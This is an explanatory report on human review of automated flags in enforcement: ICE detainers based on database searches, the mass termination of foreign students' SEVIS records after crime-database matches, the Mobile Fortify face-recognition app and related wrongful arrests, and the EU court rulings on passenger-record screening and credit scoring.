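A database search could produce such a mistake if a jail clerk wrongly recorded Mexico as the birthplace of a man born in Los Angeles. An ICE officer looking for a record of the man's entry into the United States would find nothing, because he never immigrated. The officer would also find nothing if the man had crossed the border illegally. Searching more immigration databases would not help, because they would not normally contain his American birth certificate. Asking the man where he was born and checking his answer could settle the matter quickly.

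ICE used six databases to establish probable cause, according to *Ninth Circuit Reversed and Remanded District Court's Ruling* (2020). The article reports that detention after a detainer averaged 44 days in 2017, and that people in federal detention typically waited several weeks to see an immigration judge. No neutral judicial official reviewed the detainers.

### What the courts said about detainers

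In September 2019 a federal judge in California ruled that ICE's databases were too unreliable to establish probable cause. ILRC (2021), a guide by the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, explains that the judge also barred the ICE offices covered by the case from sending detainers to states whose laws do not expressly authorise civil immigration arrests. The appeals court suspended that ban in March 2020 while the government challenged the ruling, according to guidance reproduced by the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

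Six months later, in *Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban on detainers based solely on database searches, but it did not declare the databases reliable. The appeals judges wanted the trial judge to make further findings, including on whether database problems led to unreliable decisions about probable cause, the plaintiffs' lawyer Jennifer Pasquarella told Courthouse News Service.

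A database can be full of old addresses and still correctly record who is a citizen. The best test would be to check how many detainers in a past sample named people whom ICE had no power to deport. But even a good result would leave the same problem as with the English tests. If 99% of 10,000 detainers were correct, jails would still hold 100 people by mistake.

Those 100 people need someone to check their cases quickly. The appeals court applied *Gerstein v. Pugh*, a Supreme Court decision that entitles people arrested without a warrant to a prompt review of probable cause by a neutral official. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that ICE could keep issuing detainers but had to provide a prompt determination of probable cause. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center was more cautious, saying the appeals court had told the trial judge to reassess whether neutral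 review was required.

The court also ruled that Gonzalez could continue his lawsuit even though ICE had cancelled his detainer, according to LexisNexis' *CA9 on Detainers* (2020). Otherwise ICE could end any such case by cancelling the detainer once somebody sued. One judge dissented, arguing that an injunction was never appropriate. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter enforcement, called the ruling a "mixed bag" for both sides in *Ninth Circuit Issues Class-Action Detainer Opinion*.

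Neutral review might not have helped Gonzalez. A reviewer who had not issued the detainer would have less reason to defend it, but would probably make the same mistake if they saw only the same databases. It therefore matters whether the person in jail can offer other evidence.

### 1.3 million students and a crime database

ICE tracks foreign students through a database called the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). Universities use it to report whether students are enrolled and following the rules. A student whose visa has expired can still be in the United States legally, because the visa is for entering the country and student status is what allows them to stay. The State Department calls SEVIS "the definitive record" of student status in its manual.

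In March 2025 ICE started checking the names in SEVIS against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a federal police database. Staff called this the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. But the database also includes crime victims, missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy*.

Andre Watson, a senior official at DHS, ICE's parent department, explained the process to Judge Ana Reyes on 29 April 2025, according to the transcript in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Patel v. Lyons* (2025). Staff ran just under 1.3 million names in batches and got more than 16,000 hits. They then checked whether each hit and student record concerned the same person, which left just over 6,400.

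The matching seems to have been mostly accurate. When the government rechecked the 6,400 matches, it found only 23 false ones, or about 0.4%. Most of the students really were the people in the database, but being in it did not mean they had broken the terms of their stay. Their main complaint was therefore quite different from that of the people accused in the British English-test case, who said they had not cheated.

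A criminal conviction ends a student's status only if the crime was violent and carries a possible sentence of more than a year in prison. Immigration lawyers told Michigan Public that many of the matches involved traffic offences or charges that police or courts had dropped (*Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, 2025).

### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

Watson told Reyes that his staff had reviewed the matches case by case, sorting them by charge and outcome. He estimated that 10 to 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, had spent two to three weeks on this. If they worked eight hours a day, five days a week, the federal employees had three to nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits, including the time to run the searches.

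ICE sent the results to the State Department in batches. Emails show that it sent one list of 735 students at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day with the names sorted into two groups. It asked how ICE wanted it to prioritise revoking the visas of those who had valid ones, and asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of the rest. A DHS official ordered staff to terminate the records of both groups fifteen minutes later, which works out to a little over a second per student.

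ICE staff had already looked at the matches before those fifteen minutes of review, but the later steps added little. Watson said all the names came back from the State Department, which had revoked more than 3,000 visas. The American Institute of Physics concluded that it was unclear whether case-by-case review had spared anyone.

ICE terminated about 5,500 records under the initiative. In 2024, the office that runs SEVIS had terminated about six, usually in emergencies such as a student threatening to kill a teacher, according to testimony in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A reviewer might have cleared some of the students who account for the difference between the 6,400 matches and 5,500 terminations, but the government has not shown this.

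The relevant facts were often easy to see, so more time might not have helped the students. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate, had faced a misdemeanour shoplifting charge in 2023. Prosecutors dropped it after she took a course and did community service. The spreadsheet ICE used contained a description of the charge and the word "DISMISSED". Anyone who compared that entry with the rules would have seen that it did not justify ending her status.

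Akshar Patel, an information systems student from India, had once received a reckless driving citation in Texas for speeding, but the authorities dismissed the case. He told Reyes's court that he had disclosed the citation to the government at least twice when he applied to stay, and officials had let him remain.

Unlike the people who reviewed Lavender's output in Gaza, ICE staff had evidence that could reveal the software's mistakes. But there is no sign that anyone had to name the rule a student had broken before terminating the student's record. A form requiring this would have stopped Bushireddy's termination, unless the reviewer lied.

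### A "red flag" or an order to leave?

The government mainly argued that terminating a SEVIS record did not end a student's right to be in the country. Watson called a termination a "red flag" that should prompt the university or another agency to investigate. Johnny Walker, the government's lawyer, said Patel had been in the United States lawfully throughout and that ICE could not immediately detain or deport him on the information it had.

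If that was the intention, ICE expressed it poorly. Patel's record said he had failed to maintain his status. Walker conceded that this was not the best description, and guessed that somebody had picked it from a drop-down menu because it was the only option with space for details of the database match. DHS's website said students with that kind of termination had to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities and asked them to check on the students.

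The students and their universities had good reason to take the record literally. Walker acknowledged that some schools had told students they could not attend classes. DHS said on its website that such students lost their permission to work and that ICE might investigate whether they had left. Bradley Banias, a lawyer for about 125 of the students, said none of his clients had received any warning. By the end of April there were about 60 lawsuits with hundreds of plaintiffs.

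Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who heard Bushireddy's case, asked why ICE would terminate thousands of records if doing so had no effect. The government told her that the DHS website was wrong, then said it could be correct. The page was still online when she ruled in March 2026.

Even if the government was right about the law, a university official who saw "terminated" on the screen had little reason to think the student could stay. ICE expected universities to investigate and correct any mistakes, but had given them what looked like a final decision. British universities had reacted similarly when the Home Office sent them lists of students with suspect English tests.

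### Restored records and revoked visas

ICE reactivated the records on 25 April 2025, after judges in several parts of the country had ordered it to restore individual students' records. This was shortly before Patel was due to graduate on 15 May. He had depended on an emergency order from Reyes to attend classes. Other students had no such order, and Sooknanan noted that only those who could afford it had been able to sue.

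The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. A student whose visa was revoked can finish their degree, but if they go home, they need a new visa to return. A consular official may refuse it, and courts generally cannot review that refusal. ICE also cannot delete the termination from a student's SEVIS history, which will show both the termination and the restoration.

The day after the reactivation, ICE issued a new policy that allows it to terminate a student's record once it has confirmed that the State Department has revoked their visa. The State Department may consider information from ICE when deciding whether to revoke a visa, so a match in the crime database could still lead to a student losing their place, through a visa decision that is harder to challenge in court. On 22 May 2025, a judge in California issued a nationwide injunction that stopped DHS from undoing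 the restorations or trying to deport students because of the original terminations.

The government then argued that the lawsuits had become pointless because the students had their records back. It also said their proper remedy was the Privacy Act, which lets people correct government records, though it accepted that foreign students cannot sue under it. Judges have mostly rejected these arguments. On 27 February 2026 a court ruled that ICE acted unlawfully in Patel's case, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student’s status*. Sooknanan reached the same conclusion in Bushireddy's case on 18 March, and barred ICE from terminating her record for any reason not found in statute or regulation.

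That summer, a court in South Dakota also ruled for a postdoctoral researcher whose record ICE had terminated over a dismissed drink-driving charge and a traffic violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). In July another Indian student won *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Some rulings gave students less than they wanted. In January a judge refused for the time being to make one student's protection permanent and limited it to actions based on the April 2025 termination, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Saxena v. Noem* reports.

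Two broader challenges continue. A federal court in Oakland refused to dismiss a suit against the initiative itself, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026). In Boston, a group of university leaders is contesting both the terminations and the mass revocation of visas. The government said courts could not review the revocations, but Judge Patti Saris disagreed in March 2026 and let most of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). If the group wins, students who got their records back might also recover their visas.

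ICE had not resumed the mass terminations by March 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. But the State Department said it had revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly because of encounters with the police. It has not disclosed whether its officials looked into those encounters or acted only on database matches.

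## Mobile Fortify: face recognition in American immigration arrests

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that American immigration agents use to identify people by photographing their faces. A face search in the street is much more likely to identify the wrong person than ICE's comparison of foreign students with a crime database, which nearly always identified the right one. In Oregon the app gave two wrong names for one handcuffed woman. A member of Congress says ICE officials told lawmakers that agents may trust a match over a birth certificate.

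### From a photograph to an immigration record

DHS launched Mobile Fortify in the spring of 2025, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. ICE and CBP, the border agency, use it. CBP had previously used face recognition mainly at airports and other ports of entry.

The app first sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service, the CBP system that checks travellers' faces. Face recognition software turns a face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates, so the software searches for the stored templates closest to the new one. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, if the software finds a match, the agent sees a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether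 an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

If the face search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database, according to a privacy form summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Fingerprints are better evidence of identity than a face, but the form describes taking them only in that case. An agent who gets a wrong match may therefore never do the fingerprint check that would expose the error.

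ICE wrote in the same form that it does not let people refuse a scan. The government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even if they match nobody or show an American citizen.

### Why it is harder to search millions of faces

Mobile Fortify compares a stranger's face with a large gallery of images, whereas an e-gate compares a traveller only with the photograph in their passport. The user manuals that 404 Media saw in 2025 mention 200 million images, while *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (Bloomberg News, 2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion.

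Each comparison is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. An e-gate with that error rate would let through one impostor in a million. A single search of 200 million images would produce about

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200 wrong matches.

The software would need an error rate of one in 20 billion to produce only one wrong match in every hundred searches. Real searches are somewhat more complicated, because a gallery can contain several pictures of one person and developers tune their software for large galleries. Even so, good results at an e-gate do not prove that the same technology works in the street.

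If the person is not in the gallery, the closest face belongs to someone else, and the software should report no match. Whether it does depends on its threshold, the degree of similarity required to report a match. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans, 700 of people who are in the gallery and 300 of people who are not.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 670 | 560 |
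| Wrong name | 30 | 3 |
| No match | 300 | 437 |

The strict threshold misses more people, but it cuts the share of names that are wrong from about 4% to 0.5%. It is probably the better choice for this app, because an agent can take fingerprints when the face search finds nothing, whereas a wrong name could help put someone in detention. Mobile Fortify's threshold is not public.

Bad photographs make both kinds of error more likely. If a woman is looking at the ground or half her face is in shadow, her template may be far from the one the government made from her visa photograph, and closer to another woman's. ACLU of Maine quotes a technical description of photographs taken at the border, where cameras are often at an angle, bright backgrounds reduce contrast and cheap equipment gives poor resolution. It argues that phone pictures taken in the street are even more prone to these faults,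 and that face recognition is less accurate for women and for people with darker skin.

The best face recognition software makes very few mistakes with well-lit, front-facing portraits. No test of Mobile Fortify on street photographs is publicly known, so outsiders cannot say how often it gives a wrong name. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, DHS's own list of its AI systems showed that agents started using the app before an impact assessment, an independent review and an appeal process were finished.

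### One woman, two wrong names

The best evidence of how agents use the app comes from a lawsuit over an arrest in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025, brought by a woman who appears in court records as M-J-M-A-. That morning, officers watching an apartment complex saw a man get into a white van. They looked up the number plate and found its registered owner on a list of targets, but followed the van without confirming who was driving, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Agents then stopped the van, smashed its windows and detained the seven farm workers inside. M-J-M-A- asked for a lawyer and did not identify herself.

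An agent later testified about scanning the woman's face. She was handcuffed and looking down, so the agent moved her into position for the photograph, and she yelped in pain. The app returned the name and picture of a woman called Maria, a match the agent rated "a maybe". Agents called out "Maria, Maria" to see whether she would react, but she did not. They took another photograph, and the app returned a different person. The agent called this match "possible", then added, "I don't know."

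404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that both names were wrong. The app probably should have found her, since the judge noted that she had entered the country on a valid temporary visa and the government photographs visa applicants. If her picture was in the gallery, the software missed it twice and returned two other people instead.

The app did not show how confident the software was in its results, so the agent had to compare the facial features in the pictures by eye. Two different names for one woman should have made the agent trust both less, because at least one had to be wrong. But when the court asked what had supported probable cause for the arrest, the agent cited the possible match and said that the woman spoke Spanish and was with other people who appeared to be noncitizens.

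In this unusual case of human review, the reviewer doubted the software, but that made no difference. M-J-M-A- was already in handcuffs when the agent scanned her, so more accurate software would not have prevented the arrest. It might have led to an earlier release by showing her visa record, but only if the agents had been willing to let her go. One ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would have given them little reason to release her.

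ICE took M-J-M-A- to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day, and had released her by 4 November. On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that an image search could not definitively establish who she was, and that only fingerprints would have done so. He also found that officers had made false statements in their reports, including that she had entered the country unlawfully.

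Kasubhai barred agents from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless they first establish probable cause that the particular person would escape before they could get one. The order does not ban Mobile Fortify. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. In June Kasubhai certified the case as a class action on behalf of other people arrested in the same way, and it was still active in November 2026, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

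### The detention of Jesus Gutiérrez

A scan can also help someone, as it apparently did for Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old American citizen. He was walking home from a gym in Chicago without identification when two men got out of a grey SUV with no number plates. He told the news organisations Reveal and 404 Media that the agents put him in the car, handcuffed him and photographed his face. Later, one of them said, "He does got papers." *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) retells his account and notes that the reporters wrote only that agents appeared to have used Mobile Fortify.

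If they did, the search seems to have found a record showing that he was in the country legally. That was the right result, but it came after agents had handcuffed him in a car, so the scan ended a detention they had begun without knowing who he was. The match also depended on the government having a usable picture of him. A citizen who has never applied for a passport or flown abroad may well be missing from the gallery, and an agent could easily take the lack of a match as a sign that the person is hiding something. The database search that flagged Gerardo Gonzalez, another citizen, had the same weakness.

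A wrong match could have been worse for Gutiérrez than no match. If the app had returned a similar-looking man with a deportation order, Gutiérrez would have had no documents with him to contradict it. He later sent the reporters a copy of his passport to prove his citizenship. Someone in detention would need a relative or lawyer to fetch that document, and an agent willing to believe it.

### Can a match outweigh a birth certificate?

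Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials had told lawmakers an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app indicates that the person is an alien, as quoted in 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*.

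When asked about its use of the technology, DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". It has since told NPR (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026) that its methods are constitutional and that it respects civil liberties, but it did not address the word "definitive" in either statement.

Thompson strongly opposes the app, and no written version of the instruction is public. But he was describing what officials had told Congress, and DHS could have denied it. What agents do in practice is less clear. The agent in Woodburn called the first match "a maybe", so at least one user did not treat the app's results as definitive, but that agent worked for CBP and Thompson was talking about ICE.

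It is reasonable not to accept every birth certificate, because American certificates have no photograph and a person could carry someone else's. That possibility is a reason to investigate further, for instance by taking fingerprints or calling the office that issued the certificate, but it does not make the face match right. If the match and the certificate contradict each other, one of them must be wrong or belong to another person, and agents who follow a rule of always accepting the match decide without finding out which.

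Police usually treat a match as a lead, meaning a reason to look for other evidence. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told WIRED that every manufacturer, and every police department with a policy, makes clear that face recognition cannot positively identify anyone. If detectives follow this rule, a false match only wastes some of their time. The rule fails when they look for no other evidence, or only for evidence that would agree with the match even if it were wrong.

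### Five months in custody in the Tennessee case

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she has never been there. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), she spent more than five months in custody, including almost four months in a Tennessee jail, where she was held as a fugitive before her transfer.

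The mistake began in neighbouring West Fargo, where police were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photographs on suspects' fake identity cards through face recognition software, which linked one to Lipps. IBTimes UK's *AI News* names the software as Clearview AI. Fargo's detectives received the result and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run surveillance photographs through the software. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted the error in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) and pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it.

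Newspapers generally describe this as a false match, but if a fraudster had put a real photograph of Lipps on the card, the software may have matched the photograph correctly, and the detectives would still have accused the wrong woman. Students in the English-test case faced a similar danger from misfiled recordings.

Given the same match, West Fargo police decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, while Fargo police obtained a warrant for Lipps. A Fargo detective compared the match with her driving licence and social media photographs, according to a summary of public records in Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. But this check relied on facial resemblance, as the software had. A search of millions of faces is designed to find people who look alike, so even an innocent person it picks will probably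 look like the suspect to a detective.

The same problem affects witnesses. In Florida, police arrested a man called Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Face recognition had suggested him, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a set of photographs. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* explains that the employee was choosing between a lookalike and random other men. The employee's choice therefore added little independent evidence to the face recognition result.

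In Lipps's case, independent evidence was easy to find. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, at the time of the crimes. Particle.news reports that police did not interview her in any depth until 19 December, and that the case against her ended five days later. An interview in July might have spared her most of the months that followed.

Zibolski temporarily banned his detectives from using other departments' face recognition and ordered more training. In March 2026 he apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Lipps has since sued, alleging that police used the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

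A judge's approval is a limited safeguard if the police do not tell the judge what their suspicion is based on. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a woman named Williams who spent six months in jail after Maryland police relied on a false match and concealed this from the court that issued the warrant. The group counted her as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. The true number is probably higher, because defendants who are never told about a face search cannot report it.

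Lipps and Williams at least faced criminal charges that prosecutors would have had to prove. Immigration detainees have weaker protection, because the government can arrest them without a judge's approval and does not have to provide them with a lawyer. If agents also treat a match as definitive, a detainee with a good alibi or a genuine birth certificate may be deported before anyone considers it.

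### How widely agents use the app

Illinois and Chicago said in a federal lawsuit in early 2026 that agents had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* cites people who heard an ICE official, Matthew Elliston, say at a border security conference that the figure had passed 200,000 by June. If 1% of those scans had given a wrong name, there would have been more than 2,000 mistakes, but the real error rate and the number of scans that led to an arrest are unknown.

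Agents also scan people they have no plan to arrest. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, acknowledged at a hearing in June 2026 that his department had used face recognition on protesters, and had recognised people at protests in New Jersey from earlier ones in Oregon. In Maine an agent scanned a woman who was observing an operation and told her she was now "considered a domestic terrorist", according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. She has joined a class action whose plaintiffs argue that the government is retaliating against lawful observers. The administration has repeatedly denied having a database of protesters.

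In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, and a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) made the same request two months later. Six Democratic lawmakers have proposed a law that would restrict the app and abolish a version meant for local police.

### A version for local police

Section 287(g) of US immigration law allows ICE to deputise local officers to make immigration arrests. Under the programme's Task Force Model, they do so during routine work such as traffic stops. Mobile Identify, an app for local officers, appeared in Google's app store on 30 October 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*, but it disappeared shortly afterwards. In June 2026, the news site 404 Media published a DHS privacy document about what seems to be the same app under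 another name, the ICE Task Force Module.

This version would compare a face with more than 250 million government records. The officer would then receive either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The document does not describe showing the officer the matching photograph. If the app leaves it out, a local officer would have no chance to notice that the face looked doubtful, as the agent in Woodburn did. ICE staff could make that comparison when the officer contacts them with the code, but they could not see the person, whom the officer would keep waiting at the roadside.

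It is also unclear when officers could use the app. Clare Garvie, a specialist in police technology at New York University, asked in an NPR interview whether officers would need a reason to stop someone first, or could walk around photographing anyone. ICE acknowledged in the document that officers would not know a person's citizenship when they took the picture, and that they might scan American citizens. Officers would not have to tell people they were being scanned.

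The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, so police may already have the app, but it also describes the project as still in development. DHS declined to tell NPR how the app is used. According to Ramm, 2,067 agencies had joined the Task Force Model by 1 December 2026, up from 522 when ICE approved the document. Ramm found no record that any of them had received the app and no report of a local officer scanning anyone with it.

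## The European Union's requirement that a person review automated flags

European Union law forbids authorities to take serious action against an airline passenger solely because software has flagged them. An official has to review the flag first, and in 2018 and 2019 officials cleared about five in six of the people the software flagged. The main ruling on this duty is *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). It is usually called *Ligue des droits humains*, after the Belgian human rights group that brought the case. The EU has also written human review into its general data protection law, its plans for a new travel permit and its rules on artificial intelligence, but some of these provisions do not apply yet.

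### How the software screens passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, payment details, seat and luggage. Under the EU's 2016 PNR Directive, airlines send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit for every flight between the EU and other countries. The records arrive one to two days before departure, according to a review by the European Commission (2020).

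The unit's software searches the records in two ways. First, it compares passengers with databases, such as lists of people the police want to arrest. This can find a fugitive who travels under their own name, but not a smuggler unknown to the police. To find unknown suspects, the software also compares bookings with criteria officials set in advance. Examples that governments gave the Commission include booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, taking an unusually long and expensive route, and carrying luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip. None of these is a crime, and an innocent traveller might also take an odd route, for example to visit a cousin on the way to a conference.

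If the software finds a match, an official at the unit reviews it and decides whether to pass it on to the police, customs or another authority. That authority then decides for itself what to do. People therefore make both decisions, and they have hours or days to do so, unlike an officer who meets a suspected gunman in the street.

### How many flags the reviewers cleared

The judgment relied on statistics in the Commission's review, which give these shares of all the passengers whose data the units collected:

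| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passed on after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags that reviewers cleared | 84% | 81% |

For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged 5,900. Reviewers cleared 4,800 of them and forwarded the other 1,100. The judges wrote that "at least five out of six" flags, or 83%, had proved incorrect, but the 2019 share was slightly lower, at 81%. The Commission warned that countries had not compiled their statistics in a standard way, so such a small difference means little.

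Officials who reject four out of five flags are clearly not just approving the software's output. But the figures do not show whether they rejected the right ones. They may have cleared some real smugglers and passed on some innocent people. The units often could not tell how well they had done, because police in some countries gave them little feedback on the cases they had sent.

Even small percentages affect many people because so many fly. The EDPB (2021), a board of Europe's data protection authorities, applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers a year. On that basis, the software would flag about 5.45 million people, and reviewers would clear 4.44 million and pass on 1.02 million. These estimates are rough because the passenger numbers come from 2018, include passengers on some flights that the units may not have screened, and count frequent flyers more than once.

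The board blamed many of the false flags on poor data. Airlines collect booking details to sell and run flights, so the records do not always contain a date of birth. If the software finds a passenger with the same name as a wanted man, the reviewer may have no birth date to tell them apart. A more careful reviewer would have the same problem, and someone would still have to find more information or guess.

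### The authorities' case for speed and scale

No police force could read every booking. At five minutes each, 924 million bookings would take 77 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 48,000 people. Reviewing only the 5.45 million flags at the same speed would take about 454,000 hours, or a year's work for some 280 people across the EU. The number of bookings is therefore a good reason to let software search them first, but it hardly justifies skipping human review of the flags.

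The Commission also describes cases in which screening apparently worked. Preset criteria led officers to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kilograms of heroin. In another case, booking data showed that three children were flying out of Europe alone. Officers in the country of arrival checked the man waiting for the children and found he was a convicted sex offender.

Early warning gives police time to prepare. The judges accepted that automated processing before arrival speeds up security checks, and that exempting some groups of passengers would make the screening easier to evade. Governments are still looking for ways to do more before people reach the border. In December 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed on a law for an EU digital travel app, according to the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026).

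The EDPB was not convinced that the benefits justified screening everybody. It pointed out that the Commission had offered only 13 case studies, without detailing their circumstances. In one, police arrested a fugitive who had arrived from outside the EU. A routine passport check would have identified him anyway, so the screening only gave the police more time.

The judges said that false positives and missed suspects limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but did not make it unsuitable, because it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. They added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. Without that check, the legal case for screening everyone would be much weaker.

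### What the Court required

The judges upheld the directive but read many limits into it, as the title of one commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, suggests. Campaigners had wanted them to strike it down, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022).

A reviewer may forward a flag only if something gives rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The software's flag alone is not enough. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective standards, and the units must keep records of the reviews so that others can check them. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

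The judgment also restricts the software. The software may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert, not against a security agency's other files. Officials must set any other criteria for flagging passengers in advance, include facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt, and revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. The criteria may not use race, religion or political opinions, or indirectly disadvantage people because of them.

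Reviewers are also supposed to exclude discriminatory results, which is hard to do one passenger at a time. If a criterion flags 300 people who booked through a particular agency, and nearly all of them belong to the same ethnic minority, each flag may still look reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare all 300 with the other passengers to notice the pattern, and a data protection officer or regulator is better placed to do that than a reviewer checking individual files.

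The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. Analysts could presumably still use a model to find patterns in old bookings, then write down a rule and have an official approve it. It is less clear whether a unit could use a model trained once and then frozen. Such a model would not change its own criteria, but people might still be unable to explain its results, which was the Court's other objection.

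In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB was still urging governments to amend their national laws as soon as possible, in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*. Governments also disliked the Court's limits on screening flights within the EU, which let a country screen all such flights only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. According to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, the Council's presidency cited "strong operational reasons" in a note for continuing to screen these flights.

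### Why an unexplained flag is hard to appeal

To appeal against a flag, a traveller has to know which fact to dispute. Suppose a fixed rule flags people who buy an expensive, indirect ticket at the last minute. A woman flagged by this rule can show that her mother had just gone into hospital and that the direct flights were full. Now suppose a trained model flags her instead, by combining 200 details of her booking into a score of 0.87. If nobody can say which details mattered, she doesn't know whether to produce the hospital letter, correct her luggage record or object that the model treated her home town as a sign of guilt.

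A reviewing official who does not know why the software flagged a traveller can look for other evidence of crime, but cannot tell whether the flag itself is based on a mistake. The judges feared that self-learning systems would make human review pointless and deprive travellers, particularly those who suspected discrimination, of an effective remedy in court.

The Court's preference for rules that people can explain is more persuasive the more serious the consequences of a flag are. A complex model might make fewer mistakes. If it halved the number of flags that reviewers now clear, officials would open the files of about 2.2 million fewer innocent people a year, on the EDPB's figures. That would improve privacy, but people whom reviewers clear generally face no action, while those whom they pass on may face a search or an arrest.

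The Court allows officials to keep their fixed criteria secret at first, provided the traveller can understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the reasons and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the traveller, except where state security is at risk. That exception is most likely to affect people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism, who have the most to lose from a mistake.

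People also cannot challenge a flag they don't know about. A passenger whom customs officers search may well assume they chose him at random. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that *Ligue des droits humains* reached the courts, even though no such passenger brought it, because Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly. The EDPB has since said that, with some exceptions, the people concerned should get enough information to question both the automated processing and the human review.

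### SCHUFA and scores that settle the matter

Many immigration decisions, such as those on visas, fall under the General Data Protection Regulation instead of the rules for police. Article 22 of the regulation restricts "solely" automated decisions, and a case about a bank loan has made it harder for agencies to avoid this restriction by having an official sign off on the decisions.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency explained its method only in general terms and kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

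On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. The judges wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it.

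The same reasoning could apply at a border. If software rated 1,000 visa applicants as high-risk and officials refused 980 of them, the rating would probably count as an automated decision, even though an official signed every refusal. If officials interviewed all 1,000 and refused 400, the agency could argue more convincingly that people had decided.

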